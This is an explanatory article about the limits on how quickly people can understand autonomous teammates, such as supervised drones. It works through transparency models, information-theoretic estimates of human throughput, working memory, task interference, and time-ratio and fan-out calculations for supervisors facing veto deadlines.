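# Limits on how much people can understand of autonomous teammates in the time they have

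## What must a person know about an autonomous teammate?

Human-autonomy teaming is work that people share with autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. Drones, ship autopilots, spacecraft software and AI agents can all be teammates of this kind. People in these teams need to know what the agents are doing, why, and what they will do next, because they may have to step in or at least fit their own work around the agents' work.

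Suppose one person supervises six drones that are searching a valley after a flood. Planning software moves drone 3 onto a new route, and the change takes effect in twelve seconds unless the supervisor cancels it. To judge the change well, the supervisor would want to know where the drone is now going, what prompted the change, and whether it still has enough fuel to get home. Together, these details make up the volume, which is the amount of information an agent would have to convey for a person to understand it well enough for the task. The twelve seconds are the time available, which runs from when the information arrives until the person must act or the information is out of date. Throughput is the amount of information the supervisor takes in and uses per unit of time. Here it is lower than normal reading speed because five other drones are sending video and someone is talking on the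 radio. If reading and judging take longer than twelve seconds, the supervisor decides with incomplete information or misses the deadline.

The system's default determines what happens if a supervisor doesn't decide by the deadline. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a well-known scale of ten levels of automation. At the fifth level, a system acts only if the person approves. At the sixth, which includes the drone case, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. If a supervisor is still reading when the time runs out, the system therefore acts at level six but not at level five.

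### Teams, transparency and explanation

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous agents whose tasks depend on each other. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare two machines that a pilot might trust with their life. A pilot readily sets an autopilot's heading and altitude because the autopilot does a fixed job in a predictable way. The same pilot would be reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The drone makes choices that the pilot cannot easily verify, so the pilot has to know what it will do and why. Lyons and colleagues list five things such a team needs: an agent with the authority to act, communication, some way for the person to learn the agent's intent, a shared understanding of the task and of who does what, and interdependence.

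What the person must know therefore depends on the job as much as on the agent. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, argues that what people need to be told to observe, predict and direct an agent depends jointly on its autonomy and the interdependence between team members. A supervisor who only has to permit or cancel a drone's detour needs to know less than one who may have to fly the drone by hand. Good teamwork also does not require sharing everything. In research on human teams that Lyons and colleagues review, the best performers conveyed high-level intent well and did not share all the information they had.

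Transparency means making an agent's state, actions, reasons and predictions visible to the people who work with it. An explanation is a message giving the reason for what an agent did, advised or plans. On the supervisor's screen, a line tracing the new route on the map is transparency, and the words "fog on the southern leg" are an explanation. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) distinguishes transparency from explainability by time. A transparent display shows what a system is doing now, while explainability looks back at the logic behind an action and so, according to the report, mostly helps when people don't have to decide quickly. Verhagen distinguishes them by function, with transparency disclosing information and explainability clarifying it. In practice the two overlap, since a live display can also show reasons.

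Knowing an autonomous teammate's reasons changes what people do. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe, compliance doubled when participants could see why a path planner proposed to reroute a drone. But this result concerns only compliance, and a person can comply with a bad reason as readily as with a good one.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The definition goes back to the engineer Mica Endsley, and Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used it to sort the information that an agent could show to its operator. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels. For drone 3, they might look like this:

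| SAT level | What it shows | What it would add to the drone message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Drone 3 is leaving its planned route. New route: north of the ridge, then to search area B." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the action, and the constraints on it | "Fog reported on the southern leg. Drone 3 carries the only thermal camera, so no other drone can take the task." |
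| 3 | Projected outcomes, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in both | "Arrival four minutes later than planned. Fuel on return 15 percent instead of 24. Chance of finishing the search about 80 percent; uncertain, because the fog report is an hour old." |

Level 1 alone comes to 18 words and all three levels to 70, for one drone and one change of route.

Endsley's levels of awareness build on each other, because people cannot anticipate the course of something they have not perceived. The SAT levels are separate kinds of content, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggested that in a time-sensitive situation an operator may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the projected outcome. For drone 3, that would cut the message to 49 words, but the supervisor would read about the age of a fog report without knowing what fog has to do with the route. The levels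 may therefore be harder to separate in a message than in a diagram.

Real systems have far more information to show. Chen and colleagues considered a planner that manages several uncrewed vehicles for one operator. Under level 2, they listed each vehicle's speed, agility, fuel consumption, range, sensors, autonomous abilities, communication delays and expected communication dropouts. For six drones, that is 48 values, not counting information about terrain or weather.

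*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) keeps the three levels, includes uncertainty in the third, and extends the model so that information flows both ways. The person also makes their goals, reasoning and expectations visible to the agent, and both keep track of who is responsible for what. One robot in that research, a small supply carrier for an infantry squad, displayed its interpretation of what the soldiers around it were doing. This exchange lets each side correct the other's mistakes, but it gives the soldiers more information to check, and correcting the robot takes time.

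### How studies measure understanding and workload

The standard test of understanding is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the displays and asks factual questions, such as where drone 3 is, why it turned and whether it will reach the search area before drone 5. The answers are right or wrong, which is an advantage over asking people to rate their own awareness, because those ratings partly reflect their confidence.

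A SAGAT score reflects what the person picked up while the task was running, so time pressure before the freeze affects it. But during the questions the task is paused, and the person has nothing to supervise and no deadline to meet. The score doesn't measure how long the person took to understand the detour, or whether they could have recalled the reason for it and acted within twelve seconds. The freeze also gives someone who had fallen behind a break that the real task would not have given.

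Researchers have looked for ways to measure situation awareness without freezing the simulation. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* sets out six problems with the freeze method and examines eye movements as an alternative. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, note that the need to freeze a simulation limits SAGAT's use in real settings. They collected two kinds of brain recording, from 29 and 24 people, to see whether these signals could track awareness without an interruption. *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* describes a model that combines six sensors to predict whether a person's awareness is high or low, with data from 31 participants. The model was built to predict scores from freezes with questions, so it can be used later without interrupting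 people, but any fault in those scores carries over to its predictions.

Another way is to ask questions while the task keeps running. Wright and colleagues did this in two experiments that resemble the drone case. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. An agent named RoboLeader suggested six detours in each half-hour mission, and two of them were wrong. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw the reason for it, and some saw the reason and the age of the information behind it. Meanwhile, they all watched camera feeds for threats and read messages that came in about every 30 seconds. Eighteen messages per mission were test questions, written as requests from "command" for information, with six for each level of situation awareness.

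Participants had no time limit for the decision itself, though. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggested detour, which all of them did, and the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected the suggestion. In the first experiment, they took an average of about eight seconds from alert to choice, whichever version of the message they saw. The results are good evidence of how people use an agent's reasons when they can take as long as they like, but much weaker evidence of how a supervisor would use them while drones keep flying.

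Understanding an autonomous teammate takes mental effort, which studies usually record as workload, the mental resources a task demands relative to those the person has. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They also compare the six scales in pairs to set each scale's weight in the total score. Wright and colleagues gave the questionnaire once, after three missions, so a single score covered about an hour and a half. A supervisor who coped easily for most of that time but was overloaded for twelve seconds might well report a moderate load. A study that finds no added workload on this questionnaire therefore can't rule out a brief overload at a critical moment.

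Response time is better suited to short episodes but hard to interpret. A slow answer may come from a careful reader or a struggling one. Wright and colleagues treated a fast answer as a possible sign of complacency, meaning that the person had accepted the suggestion without weighing it. They also tracked participants' eyes 120 times a second, which is in principle fast enough to catch a brief peak in effort. They measured the number and length of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) and pupil diameter, which tends to grow with mental effort. These signals are ambiguous too, since a long fixation can mean deep thought or daydreaming, and pupils also respond to light. Because the team averaged the readings over whole missions, any short peak would have largely disappeared.

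### Does a fast, crowded environment set a ceiling?

Scali and Macredie (2019), in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argue that the environment limits how transparent an agent can be, whatever strategy its designers choose. Time pressure leaves less time to give an explanation and to understand it. More entities, and more relationships between them, mean more to describe. Predictability also matters, because an agent may use a statistical model to forecast events that look random to a person. The person then sees no reason for the agent's actions, and the model is hard to explain in real time. Agents can speed up to match these demands, but people cannot, so Scali and Macredie conclude that "the main limiting factor of transparency is throughput". When there is no hurry, an agent can explain everything and wait for a decision, though it then works as an adviser and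 gives up its autonomy. They argue that an agent short of time can only compress the information or leave some of it out.

Scali and Macredie give the example of a human pilot who drives a vehicle while a software navigator supplies waypoints. When waypoints are few and arrive slowly, the navigator gives the exact position of each and the order in which to visit them. As waypoints multiply and arrive faster, the pilot at some point can no longer keep up, and transparency breaks down. The navigator could then switch to a coarser view, showing where waypoints are most concentrated and the exact position of only the next one. Scali and Macredie expect this to restore understanding if the pilot has already practised with both views, and they accept that some detail is lost.

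The 2019 paper illustrates this argument with a worked example and presents it as a pair of hypotheses still to be tested. It gives no figure for how many waypoints are too many. It also assumes that human cognitive abilities are fixed, which is more than the argument needs. Training and better displays can help a person take in more from a screen in a given time, but a limit would remain as long as the volume of information can grow faster than those gains.

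Chen and colleagues had started from the same worry in 2014, that a more transparent display gives the operator more to read and so should increase workload. But they also saw that the right information could reduce workload, because the agent can do some of the operator's thinking. If the display gives the projected fuel on return, the operator does not have to work it out from the map, the wind and the fuel in the tank. A display can also make the agent's reasons easier to understand. In one design they discuss, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment fits the task. The operator can then see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle, without opening a menu for each one.

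Early experiments did not settle whether fuller displays increase people's workload. The 2018 paper on the SAT model reviews several in which they added no measurable workload, though in one of these people took longer to respond. Looking back in 2026, Verhagen reports that more transparent agents often improve awareness, trust and performance but can increase workload.

Much of the disagreement is about what the person would have done without the message. A supervisor who was going to calculate the fuel anyway saves time when the figure appears on the screen. But a supervisor with twelve seconds and five other drones to watch probably wouldn't have calculated it, so the figure gives them more to read. It may still be worth having, since it could stop a drone from running out of fuel. But if all six drones change route within the same twelve seconds, six fuel figures arrive together, and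 whether the supervisor can use them depends on how fast a person can read and judge while doing something else.

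## How fast can a person take in and use information?

Most researchers who measure a supervisor's throughput use the bit as their unit of information. The bit comes from the theory of communication that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948.

### Bits and entropy

One bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. If a drone is as likely to turn left as right, the supervisor gains one bit by learning which way it turned. Four equally likely options take two bits, because one yes-or-no answer narrows four options to two, and a second narrows them to one. Eight take three bits, and in general, n equally likely options take log₂ n bits.

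Real options are seldom equally likely. Sayood (2018), in *Information Theory and Cognition*, gives the general rule that an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less likely events carry more information. Suppose 95 of every 100 status reports from a drone are "on route" and the other 5 are "new route". Each "on route" report then carries about 0.07 bits, and each "new route" report about 4.3. The average, weighted by how often each report occurs, is the entropy, here 0.29 bits per report. Entropy measures how uncertain the supervisor is before a report arrives. Routine reports from a reliable drone therefore give the supervisor almost no new information, though they take up as much of the screen as any other report.

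### Reaction time and the number of options

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick published experiments with ten lamps, each paired with a key under a different finger. A lamp lit up every five seconds, and Hick timed how long it took to press the matching key. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps in use. A year later the American psychologist Ray Hyman found that it also depended on how probable each light was, so that time rose in a straight line with the number of bits. The result is the Hick-Hyman law:

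reaction time = a + b × H

Here H is the entropy of the choice in bits, a is the time any response takes no matter how few options there are, and b is the extra time per bit.

In a pilot experiment in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, six people aged 25 to 30 reached for whichever button a green light marked. Their times fitted a fixed 300 milliseconds plus 31 milliseconds per bit. That works out to 331 milliseconds for two buttons (one bit) and 393 for eight (three bits), so four times as many options added only 62 milliseconds. When participants had to press the button opposite the marked one, each bit added 68 milliseconds. Eight buttons would then take about 504 milliseconds, if the fixed part stayed the same.

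If judging a drone's route were as simple as pressing a lit button, a supervisor would take 393 milliseconds to respond to one message that picked out one of eight routes. Three messages in a row, each halving the options, would take 993 milliseconds because the fixed delay would occur three times. The extra time needed for the opposite button also suggests that an agent should show information where and how the person will act on it, for example by drawing a new route on the map that the supervisor uses to cancel it.

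But the law may reveal little about the mind's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming's objection that Shannon's theorem about channel capacity depends on clever coding of long runs of messages, whereas a participant in these experiments gets one light at a time and has nothing to code. The cause of the slowing is also uncertain. With more lamps in use, each one lights up less often and less recently, so people may be slower because they are out of practice with it. Earlier studies of practice had mixed results, according to *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*. One review argued that the effect might disappear with enough practice, but two experimenters still found a sizeable effect after 5,000 and 15,000 trials.

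Designers have still used such constants. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes the Model Human Processor, a set of rules of thumb for predicting how people perform simple computer tasks. Judging whether an hour-old fog report justifies a detour is a more complex task, and no constant per bit exists for it.

### About ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. The estimate is based on nearly a century of measurements, from laboratory experiments to memory championships.

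They count bits by asking how many different things a person might do in the next second and how likely each one is. That gives the entropy of the person's actions, H(A). It would be enormous if every twitch counted, so they subtract the part that makes no difference to the task:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty about the person's actions that remains once C is known, and it is zero in a performance without errors. For a typist, striking a different key counts as a different action, but striking the same key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not.

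An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or ten letters per second at five letters per word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, far less than a randomly chosen one would, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Meister explains in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in any given second, which corresponds to 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

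The fingers don't seem to be what holds typists back. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second before he made a single solving move. Zheng and Meister's table puts this next to other activities, including these:

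| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Choice reactions | about 5 | Bits in the choice, divided by reaction time |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words per minute, one bit per letter |
| Moving the arm between targets | 10–12 | Best performance in short bursts |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words per minute, one bit per letter |
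| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per fixation, one bit per letter |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | About two objects, out of 1,000 possible, in half a second |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Speech rate times information density |

### Why the figures differ

These estimates differ partly because of how the bits are counted. The estimate is 13 bits per second for listening and 39 for speaking, even though listeners routinely keep up with speakers. The listening estimate assumes one bit per letter. The speaking estimate comes from a study that left in much of the redundancy of language, and Zheng and Meister accept that the true rate for speaking is lower.

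The reading figure is probably too high as well. A rate of 28 to 45 letters per second is 336 to 540 words per minute, at five letters per word. But Zheng and Meister also write that speed readers can triple their rate to 700 words per minute, with some loss of comprehension, which implies an ordinary rate of about 230 words per minute, or 19 bits per second.

The tasks also differ. Someone reacting to a light has to wait for it before each response, so every response includes the full fixed part of the reaction time. A typist can look ahead to the next word while typing the current one. The drawings were on screen for only half a second, so people may not be able to sustain that rate for a minute of work. Reading requires no response to each word, so it is the easiest activity in the table to do quickly but poorly.

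The rate seems to be lower still when a task mostly involves making decisions. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates the capacity of cognitive control, the ability to select and prioritise what to process, at 3 to 4 bits per second. The estimate is based on how people's accuracy fell as the required rate rose, in trials that varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it.

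Zheng and Meister say that many of their numbers are reliable only to within a factor of two. This hardly affects their argument, which is about a hundred-million-fold gap between what the senses gather and what behaviour uses, but it matters a great deal for the supervisor. The full message about drone 3 had 70 words, or 350 bits by the count used for the typist. Taking it in would require 8 to 12.5 seconds at the table's reading rates, 18 seconds at 19 bits per second, and 35 seconds at 10 bits per second. Whether the message fits into twelve seconds therefore depends on which row of the table applies, and no row describes someone who is reading while watching five other drones.

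### Why the speed of the senses does not help

The eye takes in far more than a supervisor can use. A single cone, one of the cells that detect colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has about 6 million of them. Zheng and Meister multiply these to get 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve carries perhaps 100 million at most, so the retina discards over nine-tenths of the information before the signal leaves the eye. *The restless brain* estimates that about 10 billion bits per second arrive at the retina, 1 million leave the eye and 10,000 reach the visual cortex. It puts conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less. The two estimates for the optic nerve differ by a factor of a hundred, but in both accounts only a tiny fraction of the information reaches a decision.

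The narrowing is easy to overlook because people feel they see a whole scene sharply, even though detail and colour fall off steeply a few degrees from where the eyes are pointing. The rest of the scene seems vivid because people can look at any part of it when they want to. A supervisor watching a wall of six video feeds can similarly feel that they are seeing all of them clearly. All six reach the retina, but the supervisor can follow only one closely at a time and may miss something obvious in another.

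*Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for collaboration between people and AI agents, puts the limit on what a person can tell an agent at about 20 bits per second, roughly the rate of speech. It expects agents to be able to convey far more to people, because it holds that a good dashboard or diagram conveys orders of magnitude more bits per second than prose, though it notes that the limit on visual intake is poorly characterised. A dashboard lets a supervisor see more at a glance and find the few bits that matter without hunting through sentences. But if Zheng and Meister are right, it doesn't raise the rate at which the supervisor can turn that information into decisions.

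Zheng and Meister draw a similar lesson for people who have lost their sight. They argue that a device can use ordinary speech to name the objects and people in the scene and say where they are, so it need not feed raw camera images into the eye.

### Which objections matter for understanding an agent?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a vastly higher rate, but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Reading an agent's message and judging its reasons is conscious work, so the objection changes little for a supervisor who only permits or cancels detours. It matters more for a supervisor who has to take over and fly by hand, because a practised pilot makes many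 small corrections without deliberating.

Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious processing, but of a different kind. They dispute some people's assumption that the images passing over the eye leave a rich store of detail in the brain, even if nobody can recall it. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed, but the change captured only that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees rather than 180, which amounts to log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The example may answer the claim about hidden memories, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei, whose point was about movement.

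*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, raises a doubt more relevant to agents. All the existing estimates come from behaviour, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or meaning inside the head. Jiang finds the low figure unsurprising because it covers only high-level choices. For example, a skilled cube solver decides a few times per second which face to turn, and the fingers, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube take care of the rest.

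A person's output rate can't show whether they have understood an agent. In the drone case, the supervisor either answers "cancel" or does nothing, which is at most one bit in twelve seconds, or about 0.08 bits per second. To answer well, the supervisor may have taken in far more than that by reading about the fog, the thermal camera and the fuel. Someone who ignored the message and guessed would produce just as many bits.

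### Why bits of text are not units of meaning

Shannon's measure depends on how predictable a message is among all those that might have arrived. As Sayood points out, research on cognition usually concerns what a person makes of one particular message. Shannon and psychologists of the time warned against applying his theory too freely outside communication engineering. A random ten-digit serial number carries 33 bits but doesn't help the supervisor decide whether to cancel a detour. "Enough fuel to get home" carries only one bit if yes and no are equally likely, yet it may decide the matter. The information bottleneck method is based on this difference between how much information a message carries and how relevant it is. It compresses a message mathematically while keeping what bears on a chosen question.

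How many bits a message carries also depends on what the receiver already expects. Suppose drone 3 has eight possible detours. To a new supervisor they all look equally likely, so learning which one the drone has chosen takes three bits. An experienced supervisor knows that fog in the south nearly always sends drones north of the ridge, and gives that route a 90 percent chance and each of the other seven a 1 in 70 chance. For this supervisor, a message that the drone went north carries only 0.15 bits, and a message that it took one of the other routes carries 6.1 bits. The average is 0.75 bits, compared with three for the new supervisor.

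Jiang observes that a short sentence can convey a lot when two people already share a language, a history and a situation, because the words only have to refer to what both of them know and update it. For example, a trained crew can understand "fog, going north", but a newcomer would have to ask which drone, from where, and whether fog matters. The word count of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to understand, unless one also knows the reader.

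However, because experts rely on prediction, they may misread a message that looks routine as saying what they expect. If an agent usually goes north, it would help to make a message about a southern detour look different on the screen, since the expert has the most to learn from that message.

### Working memory

The supervisor also has to keep a message in mind while deciding what to do about it. Working memory, which holds information ready for use over a few seconds, is limited more by the number of items than by the number of bits. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reports that people could repeat back about nine binary digits, or about five words drawn from a list of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit and a word from such a list about ten, so people held about 50 bits when remembering words and only 9 when remembering digits, while the number of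 items changed much less. Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, units familiar enough to count as one item. He describes a demonstration in which the psychologist Sidney Smith learned to rename groups of binary digits as single numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

Seven is probably too high for someone under pressure, because people in such tests can rehearse the items silently and group them. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) reviewed experiments that make rehearsal and grouping difficult, and put the limit at three to five chunks. In one of these, Luck and Vogel showed people a set of coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank screen of almost a second, the squares came back, sometimes with one colour changed. People noticed the change almost perfectly with up to three squares, and did steadily worse as the number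 rose from four.

So most people can't hold new routes for six drones in mind separately. An agent can help by grouping the drones, as in "drones 1 to 4 north, 5 and 6 unchanged", and by keeping the message on the screen until the supervisor has decided. Code names for common manoeuvres also take up less memory, but only after people have trained enough to remember each one as a single chunk. The coarser view in Scali and Macredie's navigator takes practice for the same reason.

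Miller's article also dealt with how finely people can judge a single tone, brightness or size with nothing to compare it to. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives the average over many studies as about 2.5 bits, enough to tell five or six levels apart. This limits the design by Chen and colleagues in which an icon's opacity shows how well a vehicle's equipment fits the task. Although an operator can make finer comparisons between two icons side by side, one icon viewed alone would convey only about six grades of fit, however precisely the software had calculated it.

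### When two decisions compete

When a person has to make a second decision before finishing the first, the second is delayed. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and presses a key to say whether it was high or low. A fraction of a second later a letter appears, and the participant presses another key to identify it. The closer the letter follows the tone, the longer the response to the letter takes.

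In *Chronometric Evidence for Central Postponement in Temporally Overlapping Tasks* (1989), Pashler and Johnston made some of the letters faint to locate the delay. Faint letters normally slow people down, but faintness made less difference when the letter came right after the tone. This suggests that people can perceive a second stimulus while they are still deciding about the first, but can't choose a response to the second until they have made that decision.

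Zheng and Meister take the delay as evidence that central processing is strictly serial. They add that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, although weighing several at once would give them a powerful advantage. Practice may loosen the limit. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues trained people on two simple tasks, pressing a key in response to a visual signal and speaking in response to a tone. Some participants eventually did both together almost as fast as either alone. Researchers have disagreed about whether these people had learned to make both decisions at once or just made each so quickly that one rarely had to wait for the other.

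In laboratory tasks with tones, the delay is a few tenths of a second, which would hardly matter to the supervisor, but decisions about drones take much longer. Wright and colleagues' participants took about eight seconds to judge a single detour. If two drones propose detours at the same moment and the supervisor judges them one after the other at that pace, the second decision comes after sixteen seconds, four seconds after the veto window has closed. Switching back and forth wouldn't help, since the supervisor would have to work out where they had left off after each switch. Agents that share a supervisor therefore need to take account of each other's requests, because a deadline that allows enough time for one request can be too short for two.

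### Tasks that share sight, hearing or language

The supervisor also watches video and listens to the radio, and some kinds of message interfere with this work more than others. Lee Brooks showed this kind of interference in *Spatial and Verbal Components of the Act of Recall* (1968). Participants pictured a block capital letter from memory and went round its corners, answering "yes" for each corner at the very top or bottom and "no" for the others. Pointing to printed Ys and Ns took them more than twice as long as saying the answers aloud. When they went through a remembered sentence and answered whether each word was a noun, speaking was slower than pointing. Each way of answering interfered most with the mental work that resembled it.

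Christopher Wickens developed multiple resource theory from findings of this kind. In *Multiple Resources and Performance Prediction* (2002), he describes four ways tasks can differ. A task may mainly require perceiving and thinking, or it may mainly require responding. It may use spatial or verbal material, and people may take in the information by eye or by ear. Visual tasks can also depend on focal vision, which people use for reading, or on ambient vision, which helps them keep their bearings as they move. The more of these features two tasks share, and the harder each task is, the more they interfere with each other.

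For drone 3, every way of delivering the message therefore interferes with another task. To read text, the supervisor has to look away from the video and process words while also following the radio traffic. A spoken message lets the supervisor keep watching the video, but it is harder to hear and understand while the radio is also in use. It is also slow. At 160 words per minute, the full 70 words would take 26 seconds, and the supervisor couldn't skip ahead to the part about fuel. A line on the map uses no words, but the supervisor has to look away from the video to see it, and it doesn't explain why the drone is turning. The best choice depends on which other task needs less of the supervisor's attention at that moment.

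Spreading information across different senses helps most with receiving a message and giving an answer. It helps less with the judgement in between, since the refractory delay also appears when one task uses hearing and speech and the other uses sight and the hands. A supervisor might hear about the fog without looking away from the video, but still stop following the video while deciding whether the fog is a good enough reason to turn north.

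## When does understanding take longer than the time available?

Workload researchers calculate a time ratio by dividing the time a person's tasks require by the time available for them. At a ratio of 0.5, the person is busy half the time. Above 1, they have to drop, shorten or delay something.

By the 1970s, aircraft designers were comparing the time that tasks take with the time available. Miller (1976), in *Timeline Analysis Program (TLA-1)*, describes a program that Boeing produced for NASA to analyse flight crews' workload. In a timeline analysis, the analyst lists the tasks in a flight, notes when each one has to happen, and estimates how long it takes. If a pilot has 50 seconds of work to do in 40 seconds, the ratio is 1.25, and the designers should move a task to another time or give it to someone else. But a simple timeline treats all busy seconds alike, whether the pilot is flipping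 a switch or choosing an airport to divert to.

Some researchers modelled workload in terms of time and others in terms of intensity, meaning how demanding the work is at a given moment, and both groups reported success. Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997), in *Combining time and intensity effects in assessing operator information-processing load*, varied both factors in simulated air traffic control. They proposed that load depends on the time needed to process the required information, divided by the time allowed for the decision. Intensity then matters because harder or more plentiful information takes longer to process. In their model, this ratio determines both how loaded people feel and how well they perform, so doubling the length of a message has the same effect as halving the time to read it.

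*Operator work load* supports the practical use of the ratio of time required to time allowed. The study tested three measures of mental workload with people using a large interactive computer system, and two proved significant and easy to use. These were the ratio, calculated for each subtask, and the operators' own ratings of time stress.

### A 60-word explanation with ten seconds to decide

Suppose an agent sends a 60-word explanation and the supervisor has 10 seconds to decide. At 240 words per minute, or four words per second, reading it takes 15 seconds. (Zheng and Meister's remark about speed readers implies an ordinary rate of about 230 words per minute.) If the radio and the other drones take up half of the 10 seconds, 5 seconds are left for reading. The time ratio is 15 / 5 = 3, and the supervisor can read only about 20 words.

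Another way to calculate the ratio is to add the time for other work to the time required. That gives 15 + 5 = 20 seconds of work in 10 seconds, for a ratio of 2. Both versions pass 1 at the same point but give different numbers above it, so two studies could report different ratios for people who were equally rushed.

Freeing the supervisor from all other work wouldn't be enough, since the supervisor can read only 40 words in the full 10 seconds. If other work keeps taking half the time, the supervisor would need a 30-second deadline to read the whole explanation, and would still have no time left to judge it. If judging takes 2 of the 5 seconds available in the original example, the agent's explanation can be at most 12 words long.

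### What happens as the ratio approaches 1?

Performance gets worse well before people run out of time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Busy time includes perceiving and thinking as well as acting. Unlike the time ratio, which also includes work the person never got to, busy time can't exceed 100 percent.

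Queueing theory gives one reason for the early decline. Requests from agents don't arrive at neat intervals, so some of them arrive while the person is dealing with another. In the simplest model, where requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait is:

average wait = average handling time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the person is busy. If a request takes 15 seconds on average to read and answer, and drones act after 12 seconds unless the supervisor cancels, the model gives these results:

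| Share of time busy | Average wait before the supervisor starts on a request | Requests still waiting after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 seconds | 34% |
| 70% | 35 seconds | 55% |
| 90% | 135 seconds | 83% |

So a supervisor who is idle half the time would still miss a third of the deadlines before starting to read the message. The model exaggerates the longest waits because it assumes an endless supply of new requests, whereas six drones already waiting for an answer wouldn't all keep sending more. But the model still shows why an average ratio below 1 doesn't guarantee that each message gets read in time.

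The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) reports that people under stress commonly focus on the cues that matter for the task and filter out the rest, which protects performance up to a point. A supervisor might read the new route and the fuel figure but skip the age of the fog report. This works only if the supervisor can tell which details are safe to skip, which is harder when the agent's reasoning is unfamiliar.

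### How many agents can one person serve?

When a person supervises several agents, the time they spend on each one adds to the same total. In 2003, the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can operate at once, a number they called the fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it:

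fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 60 seconds and each contact takes 15 seconds, a person can serve four other agents while the first works alone. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can serve, is therefore 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. If each agent adds 40 words of explanation to every contact, and these take 10 seconds to read, the fan-out drops to 60 / 25 + 1 = 3.4, so one person can serve only three agents.

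The fan-out is the number of agents at which the time ratio reaches 1. With five agents, five contacts of 15 seconds fill the whole 75-second cycle, leaving no time for the radio or for a contact that takes longer than usual. To stay below 70 percent busy, the person could serve three agents, or two with the longer explanation.

A longer explanation could still be worth the time if it let the person leave the agent alone for longer. In this example, neglect time would have to rise from 60 to 100 seconds to bring the fan-out back to five. That may be possible. Olsen and Goodrich point out that people who don't trust a robot step in sooner than they need to, so a supervisor who understands why a drone turned north might stop checking on it every minute. But if the supervisor learns from the explanation that the fog report is an hour old, they might rightly check more often.

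Olsen and Goodrich measured neglect time by giving a robot a random starting point and goal, and timing how long it made acceptable progress. In their example, a robot drives in a set direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then waits. If it drove more slowly, its neglect time would increase, but it would get less done. A more capable robot may not help if people need much longer to instruct it. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

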